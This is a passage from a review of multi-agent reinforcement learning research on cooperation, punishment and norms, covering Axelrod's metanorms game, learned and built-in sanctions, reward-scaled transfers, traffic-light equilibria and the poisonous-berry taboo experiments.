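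Patience therefore supports cooperation here, although it increased aggression in Gathering. The two games reward different behaviour in the long run. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting brings an immediate reward, while cooperating brings rewards over time if it keeps the partner cooperating. In Gathering, zapping takes time now and brings apples later.

*The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* by Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) examines how patience and network structure interact. They placed 32 deep Q-learners on a network where each agent played the Prisoner's Dilemma with randomly chosen neighbours. Before each game, an agent saw only its opponent's previous action, which the opponent may have taken against another agent. An agent with this information can follow one of four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, copy the opponent's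 previous action (a retaliator) or do the opposite of it.

Of the four types of opponent, only retaliators reward cooperation. Son and colleagues give formulas for what an agent earns by always cooperating with a retaliator, always defecting, or alternating between the two. The payoffs are 0.2 each for mutual cooperation, −0.2 each for mutual defection, 0.3 for exploiting a cooperator and −0.3 for being exploited. The table applies the formulas to four discount factors, where a higher factor means a more patient agent.

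| Discount factor | Always cooperate | Alternate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 20 | 0.15 | −19.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

A patient agent that keeps meeting retaliators does far better by cooperating, but one with a discount factor below 0.2 does better by defecting. All the agents in the experiment had a discount factor of 0.99, but Son and colleagues argue that having many neighbours has a similar effect to impatience. An agent with two neighbours often meets the same strategy several times in a row and can learn how to respond to it. An agent with twenty neighbours meets a different mixture each time, so its behaviour towards a retaliator has less influence on what it experiences next.

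The results fit this argument. In networks with random links, most runs ended in complete mutual defection once the chance of a link between any two agents exceeded 20 per cent, or about six neighbours per agent on average. Distance across the network also mattered. One set of networks all averaged four neighbours per agent, but some links led to distant parts of the network. Mutual defection stayed below 60 per cent of games when the average path between two agents was longer than 3.5 links, and it could exceed 90 per cent when it was below 3. The average number of neighbours cannot explain this difference. Defection probably spreads faster through a network with shortcuts.

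In further experiments, every agent could choose its partner from the whole population. This allowed cooperators to find each other, while defectors often chose retaliators by mistake and learned to cooperate. When agents saw only a candidate's last action, mutual cooperation spread within 50,000 rounds. When they saw the last five or ten actions, it took about twice as long to reach its peak. A longer record helps defectors tell an unconditional cooperator from a retaliator, because the retaliator's record contains more defections. Defectors can then choose unconditional cooperators, and switch partners when one starts to retaliate. Still, the final level of cooperation did not differ significantly between record lengths.

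Agents that saw only their opponent's last action cooperated less when they were also told who the opponent was, and fewer than 30 per cent of games ended in mutual cooperation. Few agents choose to play with a known defector, so it mostly plays against the agent it has chosen and only has to learn how to exploit that one. Many agents choose to play with a cooperator, so it may face several defectors and must learn to resist each one separately. When agents saw five or ten past actions, mutual cooperation rose above 50 per cent, probably because they relied more on conduct than on identity and could apply what they had learned about one defector to others.

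This result is compatible with the foraging model, in which norm-followers did better once they could identify cheaters. In that model, norm-followers had a fixed instruction to attack known cheaters, and the cheaters could not use identities to choose victims. When both sides are learning, both can use identities, and the side that learns to do so more easily benefits more.

The learned retaliation in these experiments resembles a sanction, but it does not require a norm. A retaliator defects because defecting has earned it more, and no shared rule forbids its opponent's behaviour. When agents cannot retaliate against the right opponents, cooperation breaks down. Wu tested this situation with 15 deep Q-learners that played the Prisoner's Dilemma in groups of five, which changed at random every round. In the baseline condition, agents knew nothing about each other's conduct and consistently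 defected.

Large groups create a similar difficulty even when membership is stable. In a public goods game, each player can pay into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies by r and divides equally among all n players. A contribution of 1 returns r/n to the contributor, so with five players and r = 3 it returns 0.6, and a selfish player does better by paying nothing. A player who withholds its contribution to punish one free rider also hurts everyone else. In work that Zheng and colleagues review, Q-learners on a grid began to contribute at lower values of r than agents that copied successful neighbours. These learners could see whether cooperators or defectors were more common around them. When they could also opt out of the game, they began to contribute at even lower values of r.

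### A war of all against all?

These experiments support Hobbes on one point. Two self-interested agents that want the same scarce food often learn to attack each other when nobody restrains them. Of his three causes of quarrel, only competition clearly plays a part. The agents receive no reward for glory. The payoffs in Gathering give them a reason for fear, because a peaceful agent does badly against an aggressive one, but the agents do not need to foresee this danger.

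The agents can be violent because the game's designers gave them a beam and made it the only direct way to influence a rival. As Perolat and colleagues point out, their agents cannot bargain, build consensus or appeal to local officials, as people who share a resource do. The designers also decided that the shooter loses only time by hitting a rival, and they set the scarcity that makes a hit worthwhile. Some of the firing in training is random rather than selfish. At the final exploration rate, an agent takes a random action on one step in ten, so it fires by accident about once in 80 steps.

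The agents learn when to use the beam. Aggression in Gathering rises and falls with the value of removing a rival, which would not happen if the firing were accidental. In the commons, agents first learned to leave the beam alone and took it up only after they had depleted the apples, so fighting was a consequence of the collapse and not its cause. In Wolfpack, selfish wolves hunt alone and don't have to attack each other. "War" is therefore a poor name for the state of nature in general, because selfishness can also lead to depleted resources or missed chances to cooperate.

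Hobbes also thought that war would leave everyone poor, but the agents in the commons collected more apples while fighting than they had during the peaceful collapse. This result depends on how little damage the fighting does. A hit in the commons destroys nothing, whereas every attack in the foraging model weakened both agents. If each hit destroyed apples, fighting would benefit the group only when it saved more apples than it destroyed.

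## When punishing and complying pay

In the commons game, agents learned to zap rivals because they then got the apples those rivals would have eaten. A sanction usually brings no such private gain. If a fisherman confronts a neighbour who has overfished, he alone bears the burden of the quarrel, while every boat benefits from the fish the neighbour then leaves in the water. Each fisherman would therefore rather leave the confrontation to someone else. Benefiting from enforcement while leaving others to do it is called second-order free-riding. A selfish agent complies once the expected penalty exceeds its gain from defecting, but if all agents are selfish, it is unclear who will impose the penalty.

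### Axelrod's norms game

In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1986) simulated this problem in a population with no central authority. His agents do not learn. Each is born with two traits, and traits that bring high scores spread from one generation to the next. Boldness (B) determines how readily an agent defects. Vengefulness (V) is the probability that it punishes a defection it has seen. Both range from 0 to 1 in steps of one seventh.

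*Establishing norms with metanorms in distributed computational systems* (2015) reconstructs the model in detail. A generation of 20 agents goes through these steps:

1. An agent gets an opportunity to defect and knows the chance S that any other agent will see it. S is a random number between 0 and 1.
2. The agent defects if S is less than its boldness. It then gains 3 points, and each of the 19 others loses 1.
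3. Each agent that sees the defection punishes it with probability V. Every punishment costs the defector 9 points and the punisher 2.
4. When all agents have had four opportunities, they reproduce. Those at least one standard deviation above the average score have two offspring, those one standard deviation below it have none, and the rest have one. The program keeps the population at 20, and a trait occasionally mutates.

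A defection lowers the group's total score by 16 points. If everyone's vengefulness is V, the defector can expect to lose 9 × 19 × S × V = 171·S·V points. At the start V averages about 0.5, so defecting raises an agent's score only if S is below about 3.5 per cent, which is why bold agents die out early.

An agent that punishes a defector, however, puts itself at a disadvantage. It loses 2 points, while the defector's loss of 9 points lowers the average score of the other 19 agents by less than half a point. As long as some agents defect, agents that do not punish them have more offspring than those that do.

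Axelrod ran the simulation five times for 100 generations. One run ended with high vengefulness and very little boldness, which he counted as a partly established norm. Two ended with little of either, and two with high boldness and almost no vengefulness. A population with little of either can become bold, because once vengefulness has fallen, a mutation may produce one bold agent that nobody punishes. It gains 3 points with each defection while everyone else loses 1, and its descendants take over. When *Establishing norms with metanorms* extended the game to a million generations, the norm collapsed in this way in all ten runs.

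### Punishing those who fail to punish

Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, a norm about enforcing the first norm. If an agent sees a defection and does not punish it, each of the others notices this, again with probability S, and then punishes the agent that did nothing with probability V. As before, the target loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2.

The metanorm gives a selfish agent a reason to punish. If it ignores a defection, the 18 agents other than itself and the defector could notice and punish it, so it loses 9 × 18 × S × V = 162·S·V points on average. If it punishes the defector, it loses 2 points. When V is 0.5, it loses less by punishing if S exceeds about 2.5 per cent. In Axelrod's runs, the agents became very vengeful and almost never defected.

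But the metanorm has the same free-riding problem, because nobody punishes an agent that fails to enforce it. Axelrod's model avoids this by using the same trait for both decisions, so an agent that punishes defectors to protect itself also punishes those who tolerate them, whether or not this benefits it. If these were separate traits, selection would probably reduce the willingness to enforce the metanorm, and the norm against defecting would then lose its support.

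Even with a single trait, the norm is less stable than it appeared in Axelrod's short runs. An earlier replication ran the metanorms game 1,000 times for a million generations, and the norm had collapsed by the end of nearly 70 per cent of the runs. This happens partly because agents no longer have to punish anyone once the norm has stopped defection. Lenient agents then score as well as vengeful ones, and vengefulness can decline by chance. If it declines far enough before a bold mutant appears, the mutant's descendants take over the population.

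*Establishing norms with metanorms* traces much of this decline to a detail of the reproduction rule. When nobody defects, all scores are zero and so is the standard deviation, so every agent qualifies for two offspring. The program then removes half of the offspring at random. In one example, this reduced average vengefulness from 0.71 to 0.55 in a single generation. When each agent had one offspring in such a tie, the share of runs that collapsed fell to 13 per cent.

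The frequency of collapse also depends on the mutation rate, though not in a simple way. These runs used a rate of 1 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, 40 per cent of runs collapsed, and at 0.01 per cent none did. Real societies have no such reproduction rule or mutation rate, so the exact frequency of collapse is weak evidence about them.

Recovery from a collapse is much harder. Suppose one vengeful mutant lives among 19 agents that always defect. Together they defect 76 times, and the mutant sees about half of these defections. It loses 76 points by punishing them, while each defector loses only 18. It also has to punish the others for not punishing defectors, and so loses still more. A single agent therefore cannot establish a norm against defection, although such a norm can survive if many agents share the work of enforcing it.

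In Axelrod's model, an agent has to outscore the others, so a defector benefits from hurting them. A reinforcement-learning agent compares its own actions with one another and gains nothing when others lose. It can also stop punishing without changing anything else it does, and is likely to do so if punishing loses it 2 points and brings no reward that it can trace to the punishment. Axelrod's method also requires access to other agents' strategies to copy the successful ones. Independent computers in a network usually lack this access, so *Establishing norms with metanorms* proposes a reinforcement-learning version that does not need it.

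### Agents that learn whether to punish

In most early models of punishment, agents could punish only defectors. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025), in *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, let their agents punish anyone, including cooperators, or no one. They ran each experiment 20 times, with populations of five deep Q-learners that played the Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds.

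Each agent had up to three neural networks: one to play the game, one to decide whether to punish and one to choose a partner. Agents could punish after every round. In direct punishment, the two players judged each other. In third-party punishment, two randomly chosen outsiders each judged one of the players. Some populations used both.

An agent that punished another lost 10 points, and its target lost 3. If the target had defected, the punisher also received a reward, which Dasgupta and Musolesi set at either 7 or 12 points. Punishing a defector thus led to a net loss of 3 points or a net gain of 2, while punishing a cooperator always led to a loss of 10.

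The outcome depended on whether agents gained or lost points overall by punishing a defector. When they lost 3 points, all the populations learned to stop punishing and ended up defecting. When they gained 2 points, all the populations learned to cooperate.

A good reputation could in principle make up for the loss of 3 points. Each agent had a public score that rose by 1 when it cooperated and by 2 when it punished a defector. The score fell by 1 when the agent defected and by 3 when it punished a cooperator. In some populations, agents used these scores to choose a partner at the start of each episode, and those chosen by many others played more games. Still, punishing did not become common as long as it caused a net loss.

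Timing may be part of the reason. Agents chose partners only once every ten rounds, and with the discount factor of 0.9 used here, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its value. The agents also did not prefer partners that punished, even in the experiments where punishing benefited the punisher. In those experiments, they did learn to choose cooperators almost every time.

The results below are for populations in which agents benefited from punishing a defector. Dasgupta and Musolesi show most cooperation rates as curves, so the table compares the populations by rank.

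| Who punishes | How cooperation develops | Final cooperation | Punishment of cooperators at the end | Final total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The partner | Rises steeply around episode 350 | Lowest | None | Highest |
| An outsider | Rises earlier | Higher | Some | Lower |
| Both | Rises fastest | Highest | Some | Lowest |

With direct punishment, agents at first defected most of the time and often punished cooperators, which discouraged cooperation. From about episode 140, they discovered that punishing defectors was profitable, and defectors were common enough to give them plenty of practice. They learned to punish only defectors, and cooperation then increased. But as defectors became rare, so did punishment, which left the remaining defectors under less pressure to cooperate. With partner selection added, about 10 per cent of the population still defected at the end.

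Outsiders punished defectors more accurately early on, so cooperation rose sooner. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that the agents then saw too few defectors to finish learning whom to punish. They kept punishing some cooperators, which lowers the combined score of punisher and target by 13 points. Punishing a defector lowers it by only 1, because the punisher gains 2 and the target loses 3. A society with slightly more defection but no mistaken punishment can therefore have a higher total score.

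Partner selection raised cooperation further under direct punishment and smoothed out small cycles in which cooperation grew, punishment declined and free-riding returned. But it slightly delayed cooperation under third-party punishment, perhaps because the agents had more to learn. Increasing the population from 5 to as many as 30 agents made little difference.

Reputation helped or harmed cooperation, depending on which decision agents used it for. Under third-party punishment, agents cooperated more if they could see their partner's score while playing the game. But when they could also use scores to decide whom to punish, defection spread under both kinds of punishment. An agent gets the 12 points for punishing only if the target defected in the last game, so information about earlier games is a distraction. With reputation but neither punishment nor partner selection, every agent ended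 up defecting.

Agents in these experiments learn to punish when they are rewarded for it, but the experiments do not explain where the reward comes from. Dasgupta and Musolesi compare the reward to a legal system that lets the punisher take the offender's property. But the offender loses only 3 points while the punisher receives 12, so at least 9 points come from outside the population. In a real society, someone would have to provide them, which could create a new free-riding problem.

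### Punishment as a built-in rule

In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) consider it unrealistic to assume that punishing directly benefits the punisher. In their method, APC, punishing always reduces the punisher's own reward, and a fixed procedure determines when and how severely an agent punishes.

First, each agent trains a neural network to recognise actions by others that reduce its own reward. The network assigns a share to every action another agent could take, with larger shares for more harmful actions and all shares adding up to 1. An action counts as a defection if its share is larger than an equal split would give it, which is 0.2 when there are five possible actions.

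The severity w of the punishment is the action's share divided by the largest share, so the most harmful action has a severity of 1. A punishment reduces the punisher's payoff by w × c and the target's by w × δ, where c and δ are fixed amounts. In a test with partial contributions to a public good, the severity was 1 for contributing nothing, 0.79 and 0.70 for two small contributions, and 0 for contributing in full.

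The agent also keeps track of whether its punishments work. It punishes every defection at first, then uses the probability

p = 1 − (share of past periods in which punishment failed)

Punishment has failed if the other agent defects as often as before, unless it already defected rarely. Against an opponent that always defects, p therefore falls and the agent stops wasting points on punishment.

In the public goods game with five players and a multiplier of 3, a player who contributes 1 loses 0.4. If the other four each fine a defector δ, contributing becomes the better choice when 4δ exceeds 0.4, so δ must be greater than 0.1. The cost c does not affect this threshold because a player who punishes others pays c whether or not that player contributes.

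In simulations, Tang and colleagues found full cooperation when δ was at least 0.3, for every c they tried up to 1.4. At δ = 0.2, cooperation failed if c was 0.5 or more, although the formula predicts success. They attribute the failure to weak deterrence combined with high costs that make learning harder. If an agent's reward varies mainly with what it spends on punishing, it may know too little about the effect of its own contribution.

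APC agents also played four grid-world games, with five training runs for each game. In the Coin Game, an agent gains 1 point from any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. In a foraging game, some of the 12 agents can eat forbidden berries worth 4 points, but eating them permanently reduces the value of ordinary berries from 3 points to 1. APC agents learned to leave the other agent's coins and the forbidden berries alone. In all four games, they earned or matched the highest group reward among the methods tested.

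This result depended on recognising harm. When Tang and colleagues replaced the trained network with a random one, the group's reward fell from 24.6 to almost zero in the Coin Game and from 439 to 61 in the foraging game. Adjusting p made little difference when all agents used APC, because they soon stopped defecting. It reduced losses only against opponents that did not respond to punishment.

The comparison methods show how learning to punish can fail. One gives agents an extra reward for punishing in line with a group consensus. In the Coin Game, its agents ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins. In another, a separate network chooses whom to punish and learns to maximise the whole group's reward. This removes the selfish reason not to punish, but did not produce cooperation either. Delay is a likely obstacle, because a punishment helps the group only after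 its target has learned from it.

APC therefore makes good use of agents that are willing to punish, but does not explain why selfish agents would do so. If a learner could switch the procedure off, it would avoid the losses from punishing and still benefit when others punish. The agents also share no rule. Each punishes actions that harm it, which amounts to a norm only if the same actions harm everyone.

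*LMFPPO-UBP* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removes the cost of punishing. It places 40,000 agents on a grid, where each takes part in five overlapping public goods games with its neighbours. Contributing to all five games costs an agent 5 points and returns r points, where r is the multiplier, so contributing pays only if r exceeds 5. The rules of the game fine every defector 0.5 points for each neighbour that contributes. A defector with four contributing neighbours therefore loses 2 points, so for an agent in that position contributing pays if r exceeds 3.

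Yang and colleagues report that cooperation emerges quickly and remains stable at low multipliers. No agent has to volunteer to punish, so second-order free-riding does not arise, but the model leaves out the cost of the institution that collects the fines. A defector surrounded by other defectors pays no fine, so the fines mainly help cooperation spread from places where it already exists.

### Penalties that keep up with changing rewards

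A fixed penalty can stop working when the stakes rise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 0, an expected fine of 1.5 deters defection, but if all the payoffs increase tenfold, the same fine is far too small.

Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, make the penalty depend on the rewards themselves. Their method, DRIVE, works through messages between neighbours. An agent that has just done at least as well as it expected reports its reward. Each neighbour replies with the difference

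Δ = neighbour's average reward so far − reported reward

The average covers the current training epoch, which is the batch of games between policy updates. If one agent has exploited the other, Δ is negative. The exploiter adds Δ to its reward and the exploited agent subtracts it, so points move from the exploiter to the exploited agent. When several neighbours reply, only the lowest Δ counts.

If one player always defects and the other always cooperates, the defector receives 4 and the cooperator 0. The cooperator's average is 0, so Δ is −4 and the two payoffs swap. Defecting against a cooperator now brings 0 and cooperating against a defector brings 4, so cooperation is the better choice whatever the other player does.

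The penalty is much smaller for an occasional defection. Suppose a player defects once after nine rounds of mutual cooperation. Its partner's average is then 2.7, so Δ is −1.3 and the defector keeps 2.7 points, only 0.3 less than it would have received for cooperating. Altmann and colleagues chose the average so that the method would respond to systematic exploitation rather than a single unlucky result.

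Unlike a fine, this transfer destroys no points, and it compensates the victim for taking part in enforcement. It also adjusts to the stakes, since Δ increases tenfold if all payoffs do. Adding the same amount to everyone's reward leaves Δ unchanged. Altmann and colleagues prove that the incentive to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma survives all such changes when they affect every agent equally, but the proof does not cover changes to only one agent's rewards.

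The experimenters compared DRIVE with earlier methods in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in the Coin Game with two and four agents, and in Harvest with twelve. Each method had 20 runs of 4,000 epochs. With constant rewards, MATE, an older method in which agents exchange tokens of fixed value, did about as well as DRIVE and slightly better in Harvest. The experimenters then increased the rewards steadily or in steps, let them decay, or made them oscillate.

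DRIVE hardly changed under the first three. When the oscillation brought rewards close to zero, cooperation dropped briefly and then recovered. MATE held up only in Harvest with steadily increasing rewards, and in some other cases its agents cooperated less than ordinary selfish learners. This would be expected of a fixed token, because with the payoffs above a token needs a value of at least 1 point to make cooperation worthwhile, and after a tenfold increase it needs a value of at least 10.

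DRIVE depends on honest messages, as Altmann and colleagues acknowledge. A victim seldom has reason to withhold its replies, because it would give up compensation. But an agent that understates its average makes Δ more negative and receives more points, so a self-interested agent free to choose its messages would have an incentive to lie. If no agent follows the protocol, the transfers disappear and the original dilemma returns.

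### Norms as public signals

Most drivers stop at a red light even when no police officer is watching. The drivers on the other road have a green light and expect to go, so ignoring the red light risks a crash. A norm like this can make compliance in people's own interest without any sanction, because they know what to expect from each other.

In a correlated equilibrium, a random signal suggests an action to each player, and no player can gain by disobeying as long as the others obey. The suggestions may differ, but they are linked, so each player can infer something about what the other will do from their own signal. Puelma Touzel (2026), in *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, models a norm as a pair of beliefs that a player holds about how they should respond to their own signal and how the other player will respond to theirs.

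His example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers approach a crossing. One version has these payoffs for the driver in the left-hand column:

| | The other stops | The other goes |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 3 | 1 |
| Go | 3.5 | 0 |

Suppose a traffic light shows two drivers one of three combinations with equal probability: red for both, red for the first and green for the second, or the reverse.

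- A driver who sees green knows that the other has red. Going pays 3.5 and stopping pays 3, so the driver should go.
- A driver who sees red knows that the other has red or green with equal probability. Stopping pays (3 + 1)/2 = 2 on average, and going pays (3.5 + 0)/2 = 1.75, so the driver should stop.

Obeying is the best reply to either signal. Each driver earns (3 + 1 + 3.5)/3 = 2.5 points per round on average. In the best symmetric equilibrium without a signal, each driver stops at random two thirds of the time. The drivers crash in one round out of nine and each earn about 2.33 points per round on average.

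The uncertainty after a red light is essential. Both drivers would earn more if the light showed red to both of them more often, but each would then be more tempted to go. If it did so 80 per cent of the time, a driver who saw red would know that the other had red too with a probability of 89 per cent. Going would pay about 3.11 and stopping 2.78. In general, stopping at red is the best reply only if the probability of a double red is below

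1 / (1 + 2L)

where L is the extra reward for going when the other driver stops. Here L is 0.5, so the limit is one half. A stronger temptation lowers it. At the other extreme, an ordinary traffic light that never shows red to both drivers yields only 2.25 points, less than they earn without a signal.

Puelma Touzel also calculates which norms would spread if agents copied those with higher payoffs. When double reds are fairly common, populations almost always come to follow the signal. When they are rarer, a substantial share of starting points lead to the opposite norm of going on red and stopping on green. If the probability of a double red is 20 per cent, following the signal yields 2.4 points in this version of the game and the opposite norm yields 1.8. A population can still settle on the worse norm because an agent that switches alone will often crash into those that have not switched.

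Puelma Touzel suggests that agents could use what they saw others do in the previous round as the signal, instead of relying on a device. But his results are mathematical, and he did not test whether reinforcement learners would discover such a norm.

A signal alone cannot solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting is always the better choice and a selfish player has no reason to obey a signal to cooperate. Signals help only where the best action depends on what others are likely to do. Sanctions can create such a situation. In Axelrod's metanorms game, for example, an agent does best to punish defectors only if it expects enough others to punish leniency.

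## Learning a shared rule from sanctions

In a game with two actions, cooperate and defect, a norm would obviously forbid defecting. But most societies have many rules, and newcomers often have to work them out from how others react. Agents that start with no skills must also learn how to catch violators and how to avoid becoming one. Two overlapping teams with members from DeepMind have simulated this learning. Köster and colleagues fix the rule themselves, and their agents learn to enforce it and comply with it. Vinitsky and colleagues instead let what counts as a violation depend on what the agents have punished.

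### A taboo on a poisonous berry

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, trained populations of 12 agents, eight of which foraged together in each 1,000-step episode. Berries come in 24 colours, are worth 4 points each and grow back quickly, so the agents hardly compete for food. Only the pink berries are poisonous. The poison takes effect 100 steps after an agent eats one, and each berry it eats from then on is worth only 1 point.

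The agent cannot see that it has been poisoned. If it eats a berry every five steps, it will have eaten about 20 more berries before its rewards drop, and any of them could be the cause. Working out which earlier action led to a later reward or loss is called credit assignment. It was so difficult in this world that agents without a taboo never learned to avoid pink berries.

Under a taboo, an agent that eats a pink berry gets the colour mark described earlier, which the agent itself cannot see. If another agent then hits it, the marked agent loses 35 points, the shooter gains 15 and the mark disappears.

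This penalty can arrive within a few steps of the violation, long before the poison takes effect. It is also easier to notice, because the poison takes away only 3 points per berry and an agent has to eat 12 more berries to lose as much as it would from one hit. Once agents learn that eating pink berries leads to a hit, they don't need to discover that the berries are poisonous.

In a third condition, the same taboo also covers a harmless teal berry. The agents cannot tell which of the two rules protects them. The table compares the three conditions.

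| | No taboo | Taboo on the poisonous berry | Taboos on the poisonous berry and a harmless one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent poisoned | Does not fall | Falls | Falls faster and further |
| Hits on marked agents | None, as nobody is marked | Rise, then fall | Rise higher, then fall faster |
| Taboo berries eaten late in training | Not applicable | More | Fewer, although twice as many colours are taboo |
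| Group's total reward after early learning | Lowest | Higher | Highest in the middle of training |

The totals include the points that agents lose through punishment, so both sets of taboos benefited the group even after the losses from enforcement. Köster and colleagues trained 15 populations under each set for about a billion steps and compared their earnings over ten equal periods. Populations with the extra taboo earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, though the difference in the sixth was no longer significant after a correction for making ten comparisons. The extra taboo therefore raised the group's earnings only temporarily.

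### Agents learn to enforce before they comply

At the start, the agents act at random and often hit others that have broken no rule. They soon learn to avoid this because they lose 20 points for each such hit. They then hit marked agents more often, as they learn to recognise the mark, approach the violator and aim. They begin to eat fewer taboo berries only after this. Hits on marked agents then decline as well, because there are fewer violators to punish.

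This order makes sense because agents can practise enforcement as soon as others break the rule, which untrained agents constantly do by accident. To learn compliance, they need quick and reliable punishment. If others punish a violator only 60 steps later, the loss is almost as hard to trace to the berry as the effect of the poison.

Köster and colleagues checked whether populations that punished more in the first fifth of training spent less time poisoned in the second fifth. The correlation was strong with one taboo (−0.79) but weaker with two (−0.39), where it could have been due to chance.

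The researchers also tested agents individually. They copied each agent at 20 points in its training, switched off the copy's learning and put it in an otherwise empty room with a single berry or a marked agent. They measured how long the copy took to eat the berry or fire at the marked agent, up to 30 steps. Agents trained with a taboo came to avoid the pink berry even when nobody was there to punish them. Those trained with two taboos avoided it more and were quicker to fire at a marked agent.

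The agents could not learn during the test, so they had no chance to find out that eating pink berries now went unpunished. Their restraint when alone shows what they had learned to do, but not whether they would keep doing it, so it does not establish that they had internalised a value.

In these tests too, populations that were more inclined to punish early in training tended to be less interested in the poisonous berry later. The correlation was −0.86 with one taboo and −0.46 with two, and the second could again have been due to chance. These correlations cannot prove that enforcement causes compliance, because a population that learns everything quickly would do well on both measures. The comparison between conditions is better evidence, because the designers decided which populations had a taboo, and only those learned to avoid the poison.

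### Why a pointless rule helps

An agent that eats berries at random breaks a rule with about one berry in 24 if there is one taboo, and about one in 12 if there are two. The second taboo therefore gives untrained agents roughly twice as many violators to practise sanctioning.

This practice at punishing helps agents enforce both rules, because chasing and hitting a marked agent is the same task whichever berry it has eaten. An agent that has learned to avoid teal berries still has to learn separately to avoid pink ones, but it learns this sooner if the others are already good at punishing. Köster and colleagues argue that the pointless rule helps agents comply with the useful one by improving enforcement in general.

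In their 2020 preprint, Köster and colleagues tested this explanation by varying the simulated world. They expected the extra taboo to help more when the agents lived closer together, because violators would be easier to find, and when the poison was harder to identify. They tried groups of 6 to 10 agents, 16 to 28 types of berry, and delays of 50 to 150 steps before the poison took effect. All three factors changed the benefit significantly, and it tended to be larger in more crowded and more difficult worlds. However, the results support the explanation only in broad outline, because the trends were uneven. For example, the benefit was greatest with eight agents, the number in the main experiment, rather than with ten.

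The preprint also reports that some populations with a single taboo relapsed into hitting unmarked agents long after they had learned not to, while populations with two taboos did not. A relapse harms the group because a mistaken hit lowers its total score by 55 points (20 for the shooter and 35 for the target), whereas a correct one lowers it by 20. Köster and colleagues suggest that more practice may have established accurate punishment more firmly in the populations with two taboos, but such instabilities are common in deep reinforcement learning, and the researchers do not identify a definite cause.

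Once agents have learned to enforce and comply, they have little left to learn from the pointless rule. It still keeps them from eating a harmless berry, and the group still loses 20 points each time somebody punishes a violation. This may be why the rule's advantage disappears late in training. In a society where new members keep arriving, some agents would always be in the early stages of learning, so the benefit might last longer. The experiments do not test this, because all the agents begin learning together and nobody replaces them.

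### How much depends on the reward for punishing

Agents in this world punish because the designers made punishing profitable. A shooter loses 20 points for every hit but gets a bonus of 35 if the target is marked, and the net gain of 15 is worth almost four berries. In the condition without a taboo, there is no bonus, and the agents stopped hitting each other faster than in either of the other conditions. Taboos without the bonus would probably have failed because agents would have stopped punishing, since the populations of Dasgupta and Musolesi also stopped when punishing brought a net loss.

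Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied the agents with an "exogenously determined and hefty reward" for punishing and have not shown that punishment would evolve. They conclude only that, if punishing certain acts brings a reward, agents discover this sooner when more acts are punishable. The difference between the one-taboo and two-taboo conditions supports this, because the reward for each correct punishment was the same in both.

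How much a second taboo helps could still depend on the reward for punishing. Agents might learn to punish quickly under a single taboo if the reward were much larger, so a second would help less. If the reward were much smaller, they might not learn to punish even with two taboos.

The bonus is at least less artificial than the one in Dasgupta and Musolesi's experiments, where most of the punisher's reward came from outside the population. Here the punisher receives exactly what the violator loses. Köster and colleagues compare this to medieval Iceland, where a public assembly could declare someone an outlaw and any citizen could then take the outlaw's property. But people in such a society have to agree on who the outlaws are, whereas in the simulation the environment marks every violator and no one else, without any effort from the agents.

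Köster and colleagues suggest several ways a reward for punishing might have arisen among humans. People may have helped a victim retaliate and received something in return. Groups may also have punished those who failed to punish, as in Axelrod's metanorms game, so that even a slight tendency to conform was enough to keep punishment going.

The berry world also differs from a social dilemma because a poisoned agent harms only itself and there is plenty of food for everyone. The taboo therefore protects agents from their own ignorance, and once they comply, they have no selfish reason to go back to eating pink berries. In a fishery, the forbidden act benefits the person who commits it, so fishermen would still be tempted to break the rule after learning it. The experiments show that sanctions can teach agents what to avoid, but a norm against overfishing must also restrain those who already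 know the rule.

### Pointless rules as a sign that others will punish

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) introduced the term "silly rule" for a rule that, when followed, brings no direct material benefit to anyone other than the person following it. By this definition, even the taboo on poisonous berries would be silly, because it protects only the eater. Köster and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for rules with no direct effect on anyone's welfare.

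Such rules can matter a great deal to the people who follow them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite an ethnography of the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil, whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. The men use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke. On nine foraging trips, they carried 402 arrows, used nine, and shot most of their game with a shotgun. The others mocked the one man who made extra-long arrows with bright feathers.

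*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* models a different benefit of silly rules. Its agents already know all the rules, and each either always punishes violations or never does. But they don't know how many of the others are punishers. In each interaction, an outsider decides whether to break a rule, with one group member as the potential victim and another as a bystander. The outsider complies if the bystander is a punisher and breaks the rule otherwise.

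If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 point when the outsider complies and loses 1 when it does not. If the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses points. Members can leave the group at any time for a payoff of zero, and those who leave never return. Membership is worthwhile only if more than half of the members are punishers.

An agent estimates the share of punishers as

p = α / (α + β)

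where α counts the punishers it has seen and β the non-punishers, each added to a starting value that represents its earlier experience. An agent that starts with α = 30 and β = 20 expects 60 per cent of members to be punishers. After it meets one non-punisher, its estimate is 30/51, or about 59 per cent. If it starts with α = 1.2 and β = 0.8, it also expects 60 per cent, but one non-punisher lowers its estimate to 1.2/3, or 40 per cent. A single bad experience could then drive it out of a group that is worth staying in.

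Silly rules let members collect more observations without risking a loss. If nine in ten interactions concern silly rules, a member sees ten bystanders for every important interaction instead of one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if punishers lose nothing by signalling that they will punish, the loss from not knowing the share of punishers shrinks towards zero as almost all interactions come to concern silly rules. Agents can then learn that share almost exactly before an important interaction occurs.

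The team also simulated groups of 100 agents, with 1,000 groups for each setting, and varied the agents' starting beliefs and the true share of punishers:

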